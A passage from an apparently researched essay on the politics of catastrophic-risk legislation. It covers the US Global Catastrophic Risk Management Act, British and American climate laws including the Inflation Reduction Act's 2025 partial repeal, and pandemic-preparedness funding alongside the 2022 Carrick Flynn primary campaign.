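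*Jared Brown*, a profile by the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that Brown was president of the Action Fund on Emerging Technology and Risk. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* shows that an organisation with almost the same name, presumably the same one, had lobbyists working on both the Senate and House bills. One lobbyist had worked at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and on assignment to the Senate committee that handled the bill. Another had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a Republican who had chaired the House Intelligence Committee. Rogers and Carson, a former Democratic congressman and army official, urged Congress to pass the bill in an article for a defence news site. The FAS, which atomic scientists had founded 77 years earlier, also supported the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*.

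The lobbying disclosures list bills and names but not what anyone said, so it isn't clear who first had the idea or wrote the first draft. The lobbyists had chosen senators who were well placed to advance the bill. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, and Rob Portman of Ohio was its senior Republican. They introduced the bill in June 2022, and the committee approved it by voice vote on 3 August with ten senators present. The committee's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) cites a Swedish foundation's survey of catastrophic risks and a forecast by US intelligence analysts as evidence that the bill was needed.

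The bill never had its own vote in the full Senate, and LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as having died there. But negotiators put its text into the defence authorisation bill for 2023, which authorised about $858 billion. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year since 1961, and members use it to pass smaller measures that could not get floor time alone. The House passed the 2023 bill by 350 votes to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, and Joe Biden signed it on 23 December 2022. The provisions on catastrophic risk take up about six of the law's more than 1,300 pages.

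The text lost several of its stronger provisions on the way.

| | Bill the committee approved | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The president, with a committee of senior officials | The homeland security secretary and the head of FEMA |
| Plans to keep the government running | A report on whether they are adequate | No report |
| Publication | Unclassified assessment, public response strategy | No requirement |
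| New authority | A presidential committee | None, except to coordinate the work |

### What the Act required and what followed

The U.S. Code defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, though most researchers also count permanent ruin. The Act required an assessment within a year and another every ten years, with expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security also had to write a strategy for caring for civilians in a catastrophe. They had to assume that power, water and communications had failed, that state governments could barely function and that the armed forces were too busy to help.

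FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its completion, and the department must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. But the U.S. Code sets no deadline for the strategy itself, so the department can delay the exercise and the report indefinitely by not finishing the strategy.

The department commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation. It was due in December 2023 and came out at the end of October 2024. RAND (2024) covered AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, and supervolcanoes. It found that the overall risk of a global catastrophe had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The causes it gave included the pace of technological change, weak international coordination and interactions between the dangers. RAND recommended more research on the uncertainties,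 more international cooperation, and making risk assessment part of how the government manages AI.

In *Global Existential Risks*, Pielke (2024) highlighted the finding that climate change, unlike some of the other dangers, did not threaten human extinction. A study that ranks dangers can change priorities only if officials use it when they set budgets.

Neither FEMA nor the Department of Homeland Security appears to have released the response strategy the Act calls for, but the Act doesn't require them to publish it, so an unpublished version may exist. In March 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to draw up a national register of risks to infrastructure and told states and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness. The order overlaps with the Act but does not carry it out. FEMA began a large national exercise in April 2026, but there is no public indication that it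 was the one the Act requires. Legis1 reports that the Congressional Research Service found no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

### Laws with few enemies and few defenders

Both measures passed because they required almost nothing of anyone outside the government. The Senate committee found that the 2022 bill would have no regulatory impact, and the Congressional Budget Office found that it imposed no duties on companies or states, so no industry had a reason to spend money opposing it. The asteroid search cost too little for most members of Congress to notice, and it gave work to astronomers who already wanted to do it. Supporters needed to persuade only a few committee leaders, and attaching each measure to a larger bill got it past the veto points. A law that restricted a profitable industry could not count on passing with so little opposition.

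The lack of public attention also had advantages. Neither party made asteroids a partisan issue, and planetary defence spending rose from about $4 million in 2009 to about $150 million in 2019 under presidents of both parties. Some of that growth followed another accident, in February 2013, when a 20-metre asteroid exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and the shock wave injured about 1,500 people.

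But when NASA missed the 2020 deadline, no official or member of Congress lost their job over it, although the public supports the work. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 60% of Americans said tracking asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% said the same of sending people back to the moon. Yet NASA spent several billion dollars that year on returning to the moon and less than $200 million on planetary defence. The moon programme has contractors and employees in many states who would complain to their representatives about a cut, whereas few voters would notice if an asteroid telescope launched two years late.

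The 2022 Act has even less protection, because its strategy has not been written and no one's job depends on it. Global Shield, an advocacy group on catastrophic risk, hosted a policy summit with members of Congress in September 2024. It has received money from Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who give to charity. Global Shield will need new allies in office, because Portman retired in January 2023, and Peters and Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who introduced the House version, will leave Congress in January 2027. The Act does not require another assessment of AI, or of any other danger, until December 2033.

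## Climate laws in Britain and the United States

The asteroid and catastrophe laws imposed no costs on anyone outside government. Laws to cut greenhouse gases are a harder test, because they eventually affect what people pay for electricity, what they drive and where they work. Almost all specialists agree that human activity is warming the planet, so British and American politicians had the same scientific advice. Britain wrote a target for emissions into law in 2008, with three MPs voting against. The US Congress dropped a comparable plan in 2010, passed subsidies in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and ended many of them in 2025.

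### The Big Ask

British emissions fell in the 1990s, mainly because power companies replaced coal with gas. By 2004 they had stopped falling, and Tony Blair's Labour government was likely to miss its own target for 2010. Ministers were wary of doing more. Businesses had fought a new energy tax in 1999, and the next year hauliers and farmers protesting about petrol and diesel prices had left petrol stations without fuel.

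Carter and Childs, in *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, trace the Climate Change Act to a conversation late in 2004 in a stairwell at the London office of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group. Childs helped run the campaign that followed, so this is partly an insider's account. Bryony Worthington, a climate campaigner there, disliked targets for a single future year because a government could put off cutting emissions. Suppose a country emits 100 units a year and promises to reach 80 in year ten. If it cuts two units every year, it emits 890 over the decade. If it does nothing for nine years and then drops to 80, it emits 980 and still keeps its promise. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so the total matters more than emissions in the final year. Worthington wanted the law to limit total emissions over each five-year period, a limit she called a carbon budget.

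The group's draft bill required the government to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 3% a year and report annually to Parliament, and it would have docked ministers' pay for repeated failure. Friends of the Earth's *The Big Ask* says this would have meant an 80% cut by 2050, although 3% a year for 45 years comes to about 75%. The draft did not specify how to make the cuts. The campaigners chose not to rule out nuclear power, to avoid a row that would have driven away supporters.

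The campaign, called the Big Ask, began in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead, as its public face. Greenpeace rejected the idea at first and other groups waited to see how it went, so Friends of the Earth shut down many of its other campaigns to concentrate on this one. The Co-operative Bank helped pay for it. Supporters sent postcards asking their MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition with no legal force. About 200 postcards usually seemed enough to persuade an MP, so local groups tried to reach that number in as many constituencies as possible.

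By November 2006 about 130,000 people, or about 0.3% of the electorate, had asked their MP to back the campaign, an average of 201 in each of the 646 seats. Szilard had thought even a few percent of voters too few to sway Washington on arms control, but MPs gave up almost nothing by signing a motion. In the end 412 MPs (64%) signed, including a majority in every party.

### How the parties outbid each other

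The signatures alone did not move the government. Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, had said in 2005 that no new law was needed. David Cameron changed the government's political incentives after he became Conservative leader that December. He made the environment central to his effort to soften his party's harsh image. He went to the Arctic and hugged a husky, according to *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025), from Oxford's Smith School.

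On 1 September 2006 Cameron shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth and called for a climate bill. The Liberal Democrats backed one the same day. David Miliband, Beckett's successor, had doubted that a bill was the right answer, but he said privately that Labour could not be "the only party not supporting this idea". Within six weeks he announced that the government would legislate.

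Carter and a colleague call the next two years a "competitive consensus", in which each party tried to look greener than the others. Cameron published a model bill that added an independent committee of experts. The government's draft, in March 2007, set a target of a 60% cut in emissions by 2050, which a royal commission had recommended in 2000. Campaigners asked for 80%. More than 80 Labour MPs joined them in June 2008, the new committee of experts also backed 80%, and the government gave way that October.

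Friends of the Earth wanted annual targets but didn't get them. Miliband called the targets "silly" because one cold winter could put the government in breach. Worthington, who by then was helping to draft the bill inside government, also thought they were a distraction from her original idea.

MPs approved the final version on 28 October 2008 by 463 votes to 3. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank, had collapsed six weeks earlier, and the economic crisis soon pushed climate change down the agenda. When Friends of the Earth tried to repeat the campaign across Europe, it met much stronger resistance.

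Miliband credited Friends of the Earth with a big part in the Climate Change Act, and Carter and Childs reasonably describe the group as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, because it had a bill drafted when the politics changed. But its postcard campaign worked largely because Cameron needed a cause and Labour was afraid of losing the issue to him. Labour had won the 2005 election without promising the law, so nobody could claim an electoral mandate for it. Voters paid nothing when it passed, since the costs would come later from the policies ministers chose to meet its targets.

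### How the British Act works

The Act legally requires the government to cut emissions by 2050 to below a fixed share of their 1990 level. Ministers set a carbon budget for each five-year period about 12 years ahead, so companies have time to plan. The Climate Change Committee, a body of appointed experts, recommends the size of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers can reject its advice but must explain why.

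There is no fine for missing a budget, and the proposal to dock ministers' pay was dropped, but campaigners can take ministers to court. In 2022 and 2024, the High Court found that the government's plans for meeting its budgets did not satisfy the Act, and ministers had to write new ones.

In June 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised the target from 80% to 100%, or net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. The original Act let ministers change the figure by order, and the Commons approved the order after a 90-minute debate without a recorded vote. The minister responsible wrote in Zero Hour's *We have a narrow window to cut emissions* that the Act had helped to reduce emissions, particularly from power stations, and had given policymakers a longer-term view. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, and governments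 met the first three budgets. The Act did not cause all of this fall, since the recession after 2008 and the pandemic also cut emissions, and some of the fall came before 2008.

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, by then in opposition, promised to repeal the Act. The party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the Act forces ministers to adopt policies that raise energy bills and drive out industry, while emissions elsewhere keep rising. The party would replace it with a strategy that puts cheap energy first, partly so that people can afford to switch to electric products. Its leader, Kemi Badenoch, said the law had "tied us in red tape, loaded us with costs", according to the BBC's *Tories pledge to scrap landmark climate legislation*.

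Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash* reports that May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" that upended 17 years of agreement between the main parties. Bob Ward of the London School of Economics complained that Badenoch had offered no analysis to support it, and objected to many of her factual claims. The Act sets no prices and bans no products, so its defenders can fairly say that the costs come from later decisions. But a binding target limits those decisions, as the court cases showed. Britain produces less than 1% of the world's emissions, so its cuts matter to the climate mainly if other countries follow. Several have since passed similar laws, including Denmark, Ireland and Sweden, though it's hard to know how much the British example influenced them.

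The Act remains in force, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

### The Waxman-Markey bill

American campaigners began with companies. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), a coalition of large corporations and environmental groups, went public in 2007. Its members each paid $100,000 a year and sent their chief executives to negotiate a plan for "cap and trade", a system in which the government limits total emissions and issues permits, called allowances, up to that limit. Companies can buy and sell these allowances. If one power company can cut emissions for $10 a tonne and another for $50, it costs $60 in total for each to cut one tonne. If the second pays the first to cut both tonnes, the total is $20.

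Under the bargain, the green groups would get a limit on emissions that fell every decade, and the companies would get predictable rules and many free allowances. The groups also expected the companies to bring Republican votes, which they would need because Democrats from coal and oil states were unlikely to support any limit. Both 2008 presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, had endorsed limiting emissions this way.

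Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey wrote a cap-and-trade bill. Markey had earlier led the push for a nuclear freeze in the House. The bill aimed to cut emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. At first, it would have given away about 85% of the emission allowances. The House passed it in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, and it would have failed without the votes of eight Republicans.

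The bill then needed 60 votes in the Senate. That summer protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democratic members at public meetings. Opponents advertised against "cap and tax", which they said would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost in 2020 at about $175 per household. McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, withdrew his support. Senators tried to win votes by offering to allow more offshore drilling, but this became much harder after an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

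### Skocpol's explanation and the replies

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the best-known account of the failure, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol argued that the campaigners had bargained among insiders without building a popular base. She also thought the bargain was lopsided, because a company could help make the bill as favourable to itself as possible while belonging to a business association that lobbied against it. The green groups couldn't work both for and against the bill, and they needed a deal more than the companies did, so they kept agreeing to free allowances and other concessions to polluters.

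US campaigners for climate legislation had ample money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year, and another campaign spent about $50 million on advertising and put some 200 organisers into 28 states. But the campaigns used their advertisements to make vague appeals to green jobs and security, and left the details to the negotiators. In one poll in May 2009, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

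Skocpol compared this with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010. Unions and community groups had formed a coalition in which each leading member contributed two staff and at least $500,000 in money or other resources. It had branches across the country and pushed Democrats from the left. When Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in January 2010, the coalition kept pressing them to pass the reform. Climate campaigners had no similar coalition. Republican politicians had also learned that conservative donors and primary voters would punish them for compromising on the environment.

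Some of the replies were about who was to blame. Joe Romm, a climate blogger writing in Grist, assigned 60% of the blame to fossil fuel companies and other opponents and 30% to the media. He also insisted that the bill had 51 Senate votes and that Obama could have forced it through under rules requiring only 51. Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out this route.

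Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the campaign and then joined one of the green groups, defended the campaign's strategy in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed*. He said campaigners had always known the alliance with business was necessary but not sufficient, and had tried but failed to build wider support. A reply in Time attacked the comparison with health care, pointing out that health reform was also an insider bargain. David Roberts, also in Grist, accepted that the radicalisation of the Republican Party had doomed the partnership with business, but doubted the lessons Skocpol drew from health reform. The activist Bill McKibben objected in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that partial health reform still helps patients, while a climate law weak enough to pass might do too little about the climate.

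Skocpol's account of why Republican support vanished is stronger than her claim about what would have worked. That claim rests largely on comparing the climate bill with the health care bill, which was easier to get through the Senate. Democrats held 60 Senate seats for only a few months, and they agreed far more on health care than on coal. A popular movement for the climate bill would have had to persuade senators from mining states, or Republicans who feared losing their primaries.

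Skocpol also proposed returning most of the money from a carbon tax to citizens as an annual cheque, so that voters could see a benefit. Canada tried a similar policy from 2019, sending households regular rebates, but the Conservatives campaigned to "axe the tax" and a Liberal prime minister ended the consumer charge in 2025.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

In 2021 Democrats held the White House, the House and exactly half the Senate. They turned to budget reconciliation, a procedure that limits debate on some tax and spending bills, so that the Senate can pass them with 51 votes, or with 50 and the vice-president's. Its rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so it is hard to use for limiting emissions directly but easy to use for subsidies.

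The Democrats had no Senate votes to spare, so they needed Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin refused a larger bill in December 2021 and accepted the Inflation Reduction Act in July 2022, after winning provisions that protected oil and gas leasing. *Same old story with a different ending*, a study of people who work on American climate policy, concludes that the law could pass in a polarised Congress because it rewarded clean energy without punishing fossil fuel interests. No Republican voted for it. When a Republican candidate in Georgia blamed Senator Ossoff for the law and for inflation, Brasch (2026) pointed out in *Was Jon Ossoff the ‘deciding vote’ in 2022 Inflation Reduction Act passage* that Vice-President Kamala Harris had broken the Senate tie.

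The Act paid companies 30% of the cost of a new solar or wind farm, or about 2.75 cents for each kilowatt-hour it produced over ten years, if they met wage standards. It also subsidised factories that made batteries and solar panels, and gave buyers of new electric cars up to $7,500. Most of the subsidies were tax credits with no overall limit. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir, 2026) cites estimates of their ten-year cost ranging from $391 billion to $1.2 trillion.

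The law's designers also hoped that people who benefited from it would organise to keep those benefits, making later politicians afraid to take them away. Political scientists call this policy feedback. Much of the money went to places that had voted against the Democrats, the party providing it. By May 2025, according to The New Republic, companies had announced $642 billion of clean energy investment in Republican House districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones.

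Many observers expected the Inflation Reduction Act's benefits to Republican districts to protect it from repeal. A former Republican energy regulator wrote in August 2024 that repeal of the solar credit was "extremely unlikely". *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might resist full repeal. A consultant quoted in Semafor's *Congress is about to put Biden's climate strategy to the test* expected the benefits to those districts to keep most of the credits safe.

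### What Congress repealed

Republicans used the same budget procedure to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with Vice-President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate. Donald Trump signed it on 4 July 2025. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) and its companion paper on cars, homes and fuels.

| Subsidy | What the 2025 law did |
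|---|---|
| Electric cars, new, used and commercial | Ended for purchases after 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels, heat pumps and insulation | Ended after 2025 |
| New wind and solar farms | Limited to projects begun by 4 July 2026 or running before 2028 |
| Clean hydrogen | Brought the deadline to start building forward five years, to the end of 2027 |
| Factories making clean energy parts | Kept, at about half the cost |
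| Other new zero-emission power, including nuclear and geothermal | Kept in full for projects begun before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Low-carbon fuels, including biofuels | Extended by two years, to the end of 2029 |

Households lost the most. According to the Congressional Research Service, ending the three electric vehicle credits, one of which went to businesses, saves the government about $190 billion by 2034, and ending the two main home energy credits saves another $99 billion. About 488,000 people claimed the credit for a new electric car in 2023, for an average of $6,709 each. They were scattered across the country, and most had no reason to defend a payment they had already received.

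The surviving credits mostly went to industries that had Republican support before 2022. Farmers grow the crops for biofuels, oil companies use captured carbon dioxide to force more oil out of the ground, and Republicans have long favoured nuclear power. The Inflation Reduction Act had not created these industries, although they defended their benefits.

Wind shows the same pattern. The House version of the 2025 bill would have given developers only 60 days after enactment to start building, and the final law gave them a year. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska and Iowa's two Republican senators pressed for the longer period. Iowa has a decades-old wind industry and gets more than half its electricity from wind. *Setbacks and Silver Linings* (2025), by C2ES, a group that supports climate policy, credits Republicans with a "scalpel" approach to sources other than wind and solar, but estimates that the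 restrictions on those two will lead to more than 1.6 million fewer jobs.

Critics of the subsidies had reasons besides party loyalty. The credits were expensive, and some of the money paid for projects that companies would have built anyway. Balkir offers some support for the second point. Places that qualified for larger credits gained 33% more renewable capacity than similar counties, but only 11% more after allowing for projects companies had already planned. Muresianu, in *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Changes Green Energy Tax Credits*, argues that the credits were also a less effective way to cut emissions than a carbon tax.

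### How the factory districts voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking their party to be "targeted and pragmatic" in changing the credits. By May only 14 were still asking for changes, while 38 colleagues demanded full repeal, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*. On 22 May the House passed its version by 215 votes to 214. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it and the other missed the vote, according to Time's *House Republicans' 'Big Beautiful Bill' Might Kill Jobs*.

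Republicans represented 18 of the 20 districts that had gained the most clean energy investment, and Grist found that all 18 voted for the bill. The Spokesman-Review reported that Republicans also represented 17 of the 20 districts due to gain the most from the factory credit alone, and all 17 voted for it. This was a severe test of the theory because the bill would have failed that day if any one of these members had switched. The two Republicans who voted against it were conservatives, and neither was defending the credits.

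Members had other things to bargain for. Republicans from high-tax states such as New York won a rise in the limit on deducting state and local taxes, from $10,000 to $40,000, a change their constituents would notice at once. The bill also carried most of Trump's domestic programme, so voting against it to save a Democratic law meant defying the president. Local interests can count for more when the stakes for the party are lower. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate* gives a 2023 vote on solar tariffs as an example.

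### Whether voters gave credit

Members of Congress had little to fear from voters who didn't connect the factories with the law. For *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026) surveyed 5,026 adults in 2024 and measured how far each lived from new projects. The fifth who lived nearest were about six percentage points more likely to have noticed a project than the fifth who lived farthest away. But they were no more likely to say that Joe Biden's administration was responsible, and the data rule out an effect above roughly seven points. Overall, 41% of Americans held Biden responsible, eight points fewer than held their governor responsible.

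The researchers also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors commented on them more often than the White House did, and Republican governors never credited Biden. Companies usually thanked state and local officials. They had reason to, since states had supplied land, roads and money, and a company with a 30-year investment wants support from both parties.

Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd visited two Ford battery projects, in Kentucky and Michigan, for the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up*. The Kentucky plant was due to bring one job for every 22 people in the county. Local leaders welcomed the jobs but thought the plants would go ahead whatever Congress did. Many of the future workers had not been hired yet, so they couldn't organise. Opponents of the Michigan plant already lived nearby, and in August 2024 they helped to replace three members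 of the local township board. The local leaders' confidence was also misplaced, because in December 2025 Ford said it would switch both plants away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

The election results fit the surveys. Bergquist and Shepherd found no gain for Harris in 2024 in counties with new clean energy factories. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) compared counties that received investment with similar ones that didn't, and found no consistent reward or punishment in races for president, Congress or governor. Democrats may have gained in some places. Pike estimates a shift of two to three points toward them in communities hurt by both foreign competition and the decline of fossil fuels. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, reports slightly better results in places that received federal projects.

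Opinion about renewable energy did change. Balkir compared places that qualified for larger credits with other counties dependent on fossil fuel jobs. Support for state rules requiring renewable power rose five points more in the places with larger credits, and more than ten points more among people who called themselves weak Republicans. Support for limits on carbon emissions did not rise. The subsidies may therefore have increased support for wind and solar power, but not for the politicians who funded them or for wider climate policy.

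### Which designs last

The British Act has lasted 18 years, 14 of them under prime ministers from a party that was in opposition when it passed, while Congress cut the American subsidies after less than three years. Legal protection can't explain the difference, because Britain has no equivalent of the US Senate filibuster and a simple majority of MPs could have repealed the Act at any time.

The British Act lasted partly because both main parties could claim credit for it. Cameron had demanded the law before Labour agreed to it, so repeal would have embarrassed him. Keeping it also required little of his governments, which ended new subsidies for onshore wind and cut help with home insulation but left the targets alone, since others would face the consequences of missing them. A law that sets goals and leaves the means to later governments can survive a long time without guaranteeing much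 action. It becomes vulnerable when the goals start to constrain ministers, and the Conservatives turned against the Act after the net zero target made it more demanding.

The Inflation Reduction Act funded action immediately, but Republicans had no part in writing it. Democrats passed it with 51 Senate votes, and Republicans could repeal it with the same number. If the Senate had passed a cap on emissions with 60 votes in 2010, the cap would have been harder to repeal, though a later Congress could still have cut funding for the regulators enforcing it.

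Payments tied to a particular project have proved safer than either kind of promise. The repeal let American wind and solar farms begun before 2025 keep their old tax credits. Since 2014, wind farm developers in Britain have signed contracts that fix the price of their electricity, usually for 15 years. Repealing the Climate Change Act would not cancel these contracts, and a government that broke them would probably have to pay compensation.

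## Pandemic prevention and the Carrick Flynn campaign

The Inflation Reduction Act began in 2021 as a much larger bill, and early versions included billions of dollars to prevent the next pandemic. Covid-19 had by then killed more than 600,000 Americans, which gave campaigners a chance to change policy that campaigners on risks such as asteroids rarely get, but Congress still cut the money. The cause's main donor then tried to elect Carrick Flynn to champion it, but Flynn lost his 2022 primary in Oregon.

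### A plan without a constituency

In March 2021, President Joe Biden asked for $30 billion over four years for pandemic prevention as part of a jobs and infrastructure plan. That summer, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats defended the full amount in a letter published by her office. In September, the White House published the longer plan behind the request, *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021).

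The White House's pandemic preparedness plan would have cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. Biden's science adviser, Eric Lander, said in the *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021) that the money would pay for faster vaccines and drugs, early warning of outbreaks, stronger public health systems, and stockpiles of protective equipment. He also wanted home tests cheap enough for everybody to use daily. A full-time "Mission Control", modelled on the Apollo moon programme, would track progress and move money between projects.

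Lander cited an estimate that Covid-19 had cost the United States $16 trillion, counting deaths, illness and lost output. At that cost, the plan would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by 0.41 percentage points ($65.3 billion ÷ $16 trillion).

| Date | Proposal | Money for pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Biden's jobs plan | $30 billion |
| August 2021 | Senate Democrats' draft | About $5 billion |
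| September 2021 | White House's revised request | At least $15 billion, as a first instalment |
| September 2021 | House bill as introduced | $15.8 billion |
| November 2021 | House bill as revised | $3 billion |
| August 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | None |

The August 2021 figure comes from Senate aides quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Is Congress Shortchanging Pandemic Preparedness Funding?* (2021), and the House figures come from KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). House Democrats halved their whole bill that autumn, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but cut its preparedness funding by 81%. They kept another $7 billion for health departments, which some people also counted as preparedness funding.

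Lee Harris explained in The American Prospect why this item was easy to cut. Senator Joe Manchin's objections to the total cost forced Democrats to choose among their priorities. If they dropped a benefit for retirees, the retirees' lobby would protest, but no comparable group represented people who might die in a future outbreak. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, made a similar complaint in The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. Members of Congress also knew that voters tend to reward relief after a disaster more than preparation for one.

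Biden tried again in March 2022 with a request that included $40 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines, drugs and tests, according to the White House's *The Biden Administration’s Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense* (2022). Congress didn't provide that money either.

### Guarding Against Pandemics

Guarding Against Pandemics lobbied full time for the $30 billion. Gabe Bankman-Fried, a former trader and congressional aide, founded the group in 2020 as a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. Its main funder was his older brother Sam, who had become a billionaire by founding FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Both brothers supported effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good.

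The group's appeal for donors, *Guarding Against Pandemics*, describes two advertising campaigns costing at least $100,000 each and the hiring of a Washington lobbying firm. InfluenceWatch's *Gabe Bankman-Fried* reports that the group hired 26 lobbyists, spent over $1 million on lobbying in 2022 and bought a $3.3 million townhouse near the Capitol. The group also put more than $500,000 into a Denver ballot measure that would have taxed cannabis to fund pandemic research, but voters rejected it in November 2021.

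The brothers preferred to work quietly. Sam Bankman-Fried told Harris that the issue would stall in Congress if it became partisan. The asteroid survey and the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act had passed without much public attention, but they cost very little. A request for $30 billion was too large to go unnoticed when Democrats needed savings.

One reader of the group's appeal asked how the group could be non-partisan while collecting donations through ActBlue, a Democratic fundraising service. Another thought the country's health agencies needed reform before more money.

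The careers charity 80,000 Hours, part of the same movement, argued in *Let’s get serious about preventing the next pandemic* that the sum at stake made the lobbying clearly worth trying. The argument is reasonable, since a $5 million campaign would bring in its own cost in extra public spending, on average, if it raised the chance of winning $30 billion by 1 in 6,000. But the $30 billion would come from taxpayers, so the campaign would do good only if the government spent the money better than it would otherwise have been spent.

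### The race in Oregon's 6th district

Gabe Bankman-Fried concluded that pandemic prevention had "millions of supporters and no champions", NBC News reported in *Brothers behind Democrats' 'crypto PAC' say they're actually pandemic-focused*. In January 2022 a new committee, Protect Our Future PAC, began trying to elect such champions. Guarding Against Pandemics vetted and endorsed candidates of both parties, and the PAC then chose which of those Democrats to spend money on. The PAC had raised $28 million by the end of June, including $23 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's profile *Protect Our Future PAC*.

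Its favourite was Carrick Flynn, who ran in a new district that stretched from Portland's south-western suburbs past Salem to the Coast Range. VanderHart (2022) traced Flynn's life and his links to the donors in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?* Flynn grew up poor in the small town of Vernonia and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's house. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship and then Yale Law School. He worked abroad on legal and human rights issues, and later studied the risks of AI at Oxford, a centre of effective altruism. He moved back to Oregon in 2020.

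Flynn had also helped to write a policy that was included in the White House plan, and he said he was running largely because Congress had dropped it. Flynn said he had never spoken to Sam Bankman-Fried, but his own former boss at Oxford, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, awarded pandemic grants at Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded partly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In February Snyder-Beattie urged other effective altruists to give Flynn the legal maximum, then $5,800 for the primary and general elections combined. By late April the campaign had raised $830,000, mostly from outside Oregon.

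The PAC spent far more. Jaquiss reported in *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* that it had spent $5.8 million by 6 April, including a single $847,000 payment for canvassers, while Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with strong union support, had raised less than $600,000. The PAC eventually spent $10.5 million for Flynn and nearly $940,000 against Salinas, the only Democrat it had attacked by late July.

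Flynn's opponents were angriest about a smaller sum, the roughly $1 million that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, was spending on advertisements for him. They learned of it on 11 April. The PAC rarely intervened in primaries, and the field included three women of colour who had held public office. Six rival candidates jointly condemned the spending, and Oregon's Senator Jeff Merkley called it "flat-out wrong". BOLD PAC, which supports Hispanic Democrats, protested and spent more than $1 million helping Salinas. House Majority PAC said backing Flynn would help keep a Democratic majority. Filings later showed that Sam Bankman-Fried had given House Majority PAC $6 million that spring, which looked bad but didn't prove a deal.

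Salinas won on 17 May. The figures are from Ballotpedia's *Oregon's 6th Congressional District election, 2022 (May 17 Democratic primary)*.

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Salinas | 26,101 | 36.8% |
| Carrick Flynn | 13,052 | 18.4% |
| Cody Reynolds | 7,951 | 11.2% |
| Loretta Smith | 7,064 | 10.0% |
| Five others and write-ins | 16,811 | 23.7% |

To win, Flynn would have needed 6,525 of Salinas's voters, or 9% of everyone who voted, to switch to him. Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Lost to Andrea Salinas* (2022) reported that national super PACs spent more than $13 million on his behalf, which comes to about $1,000 for each vote he received.

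### The price of a seat

Some of Flynn's supporters published calculations for the race, though Sam Bankman-Fried did not. After the defeat, one supporter estimated that $13 million had bought a 30% chance of winning the nomination, a figure from a forecasting website, and that the nominee would have had an 80% chance of winning in November. That put the cost of a seat at $13 million ÷ (0.30 × 0.80), or about $54 million. The supporter thought the bet was worth making again.

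The sum credits the money with Flynn's entire chance of winning, when he might have won without it. The correct formula is:

cost per seat = money spent ÷ (rise in the chance of nomination × chance of winning in November)

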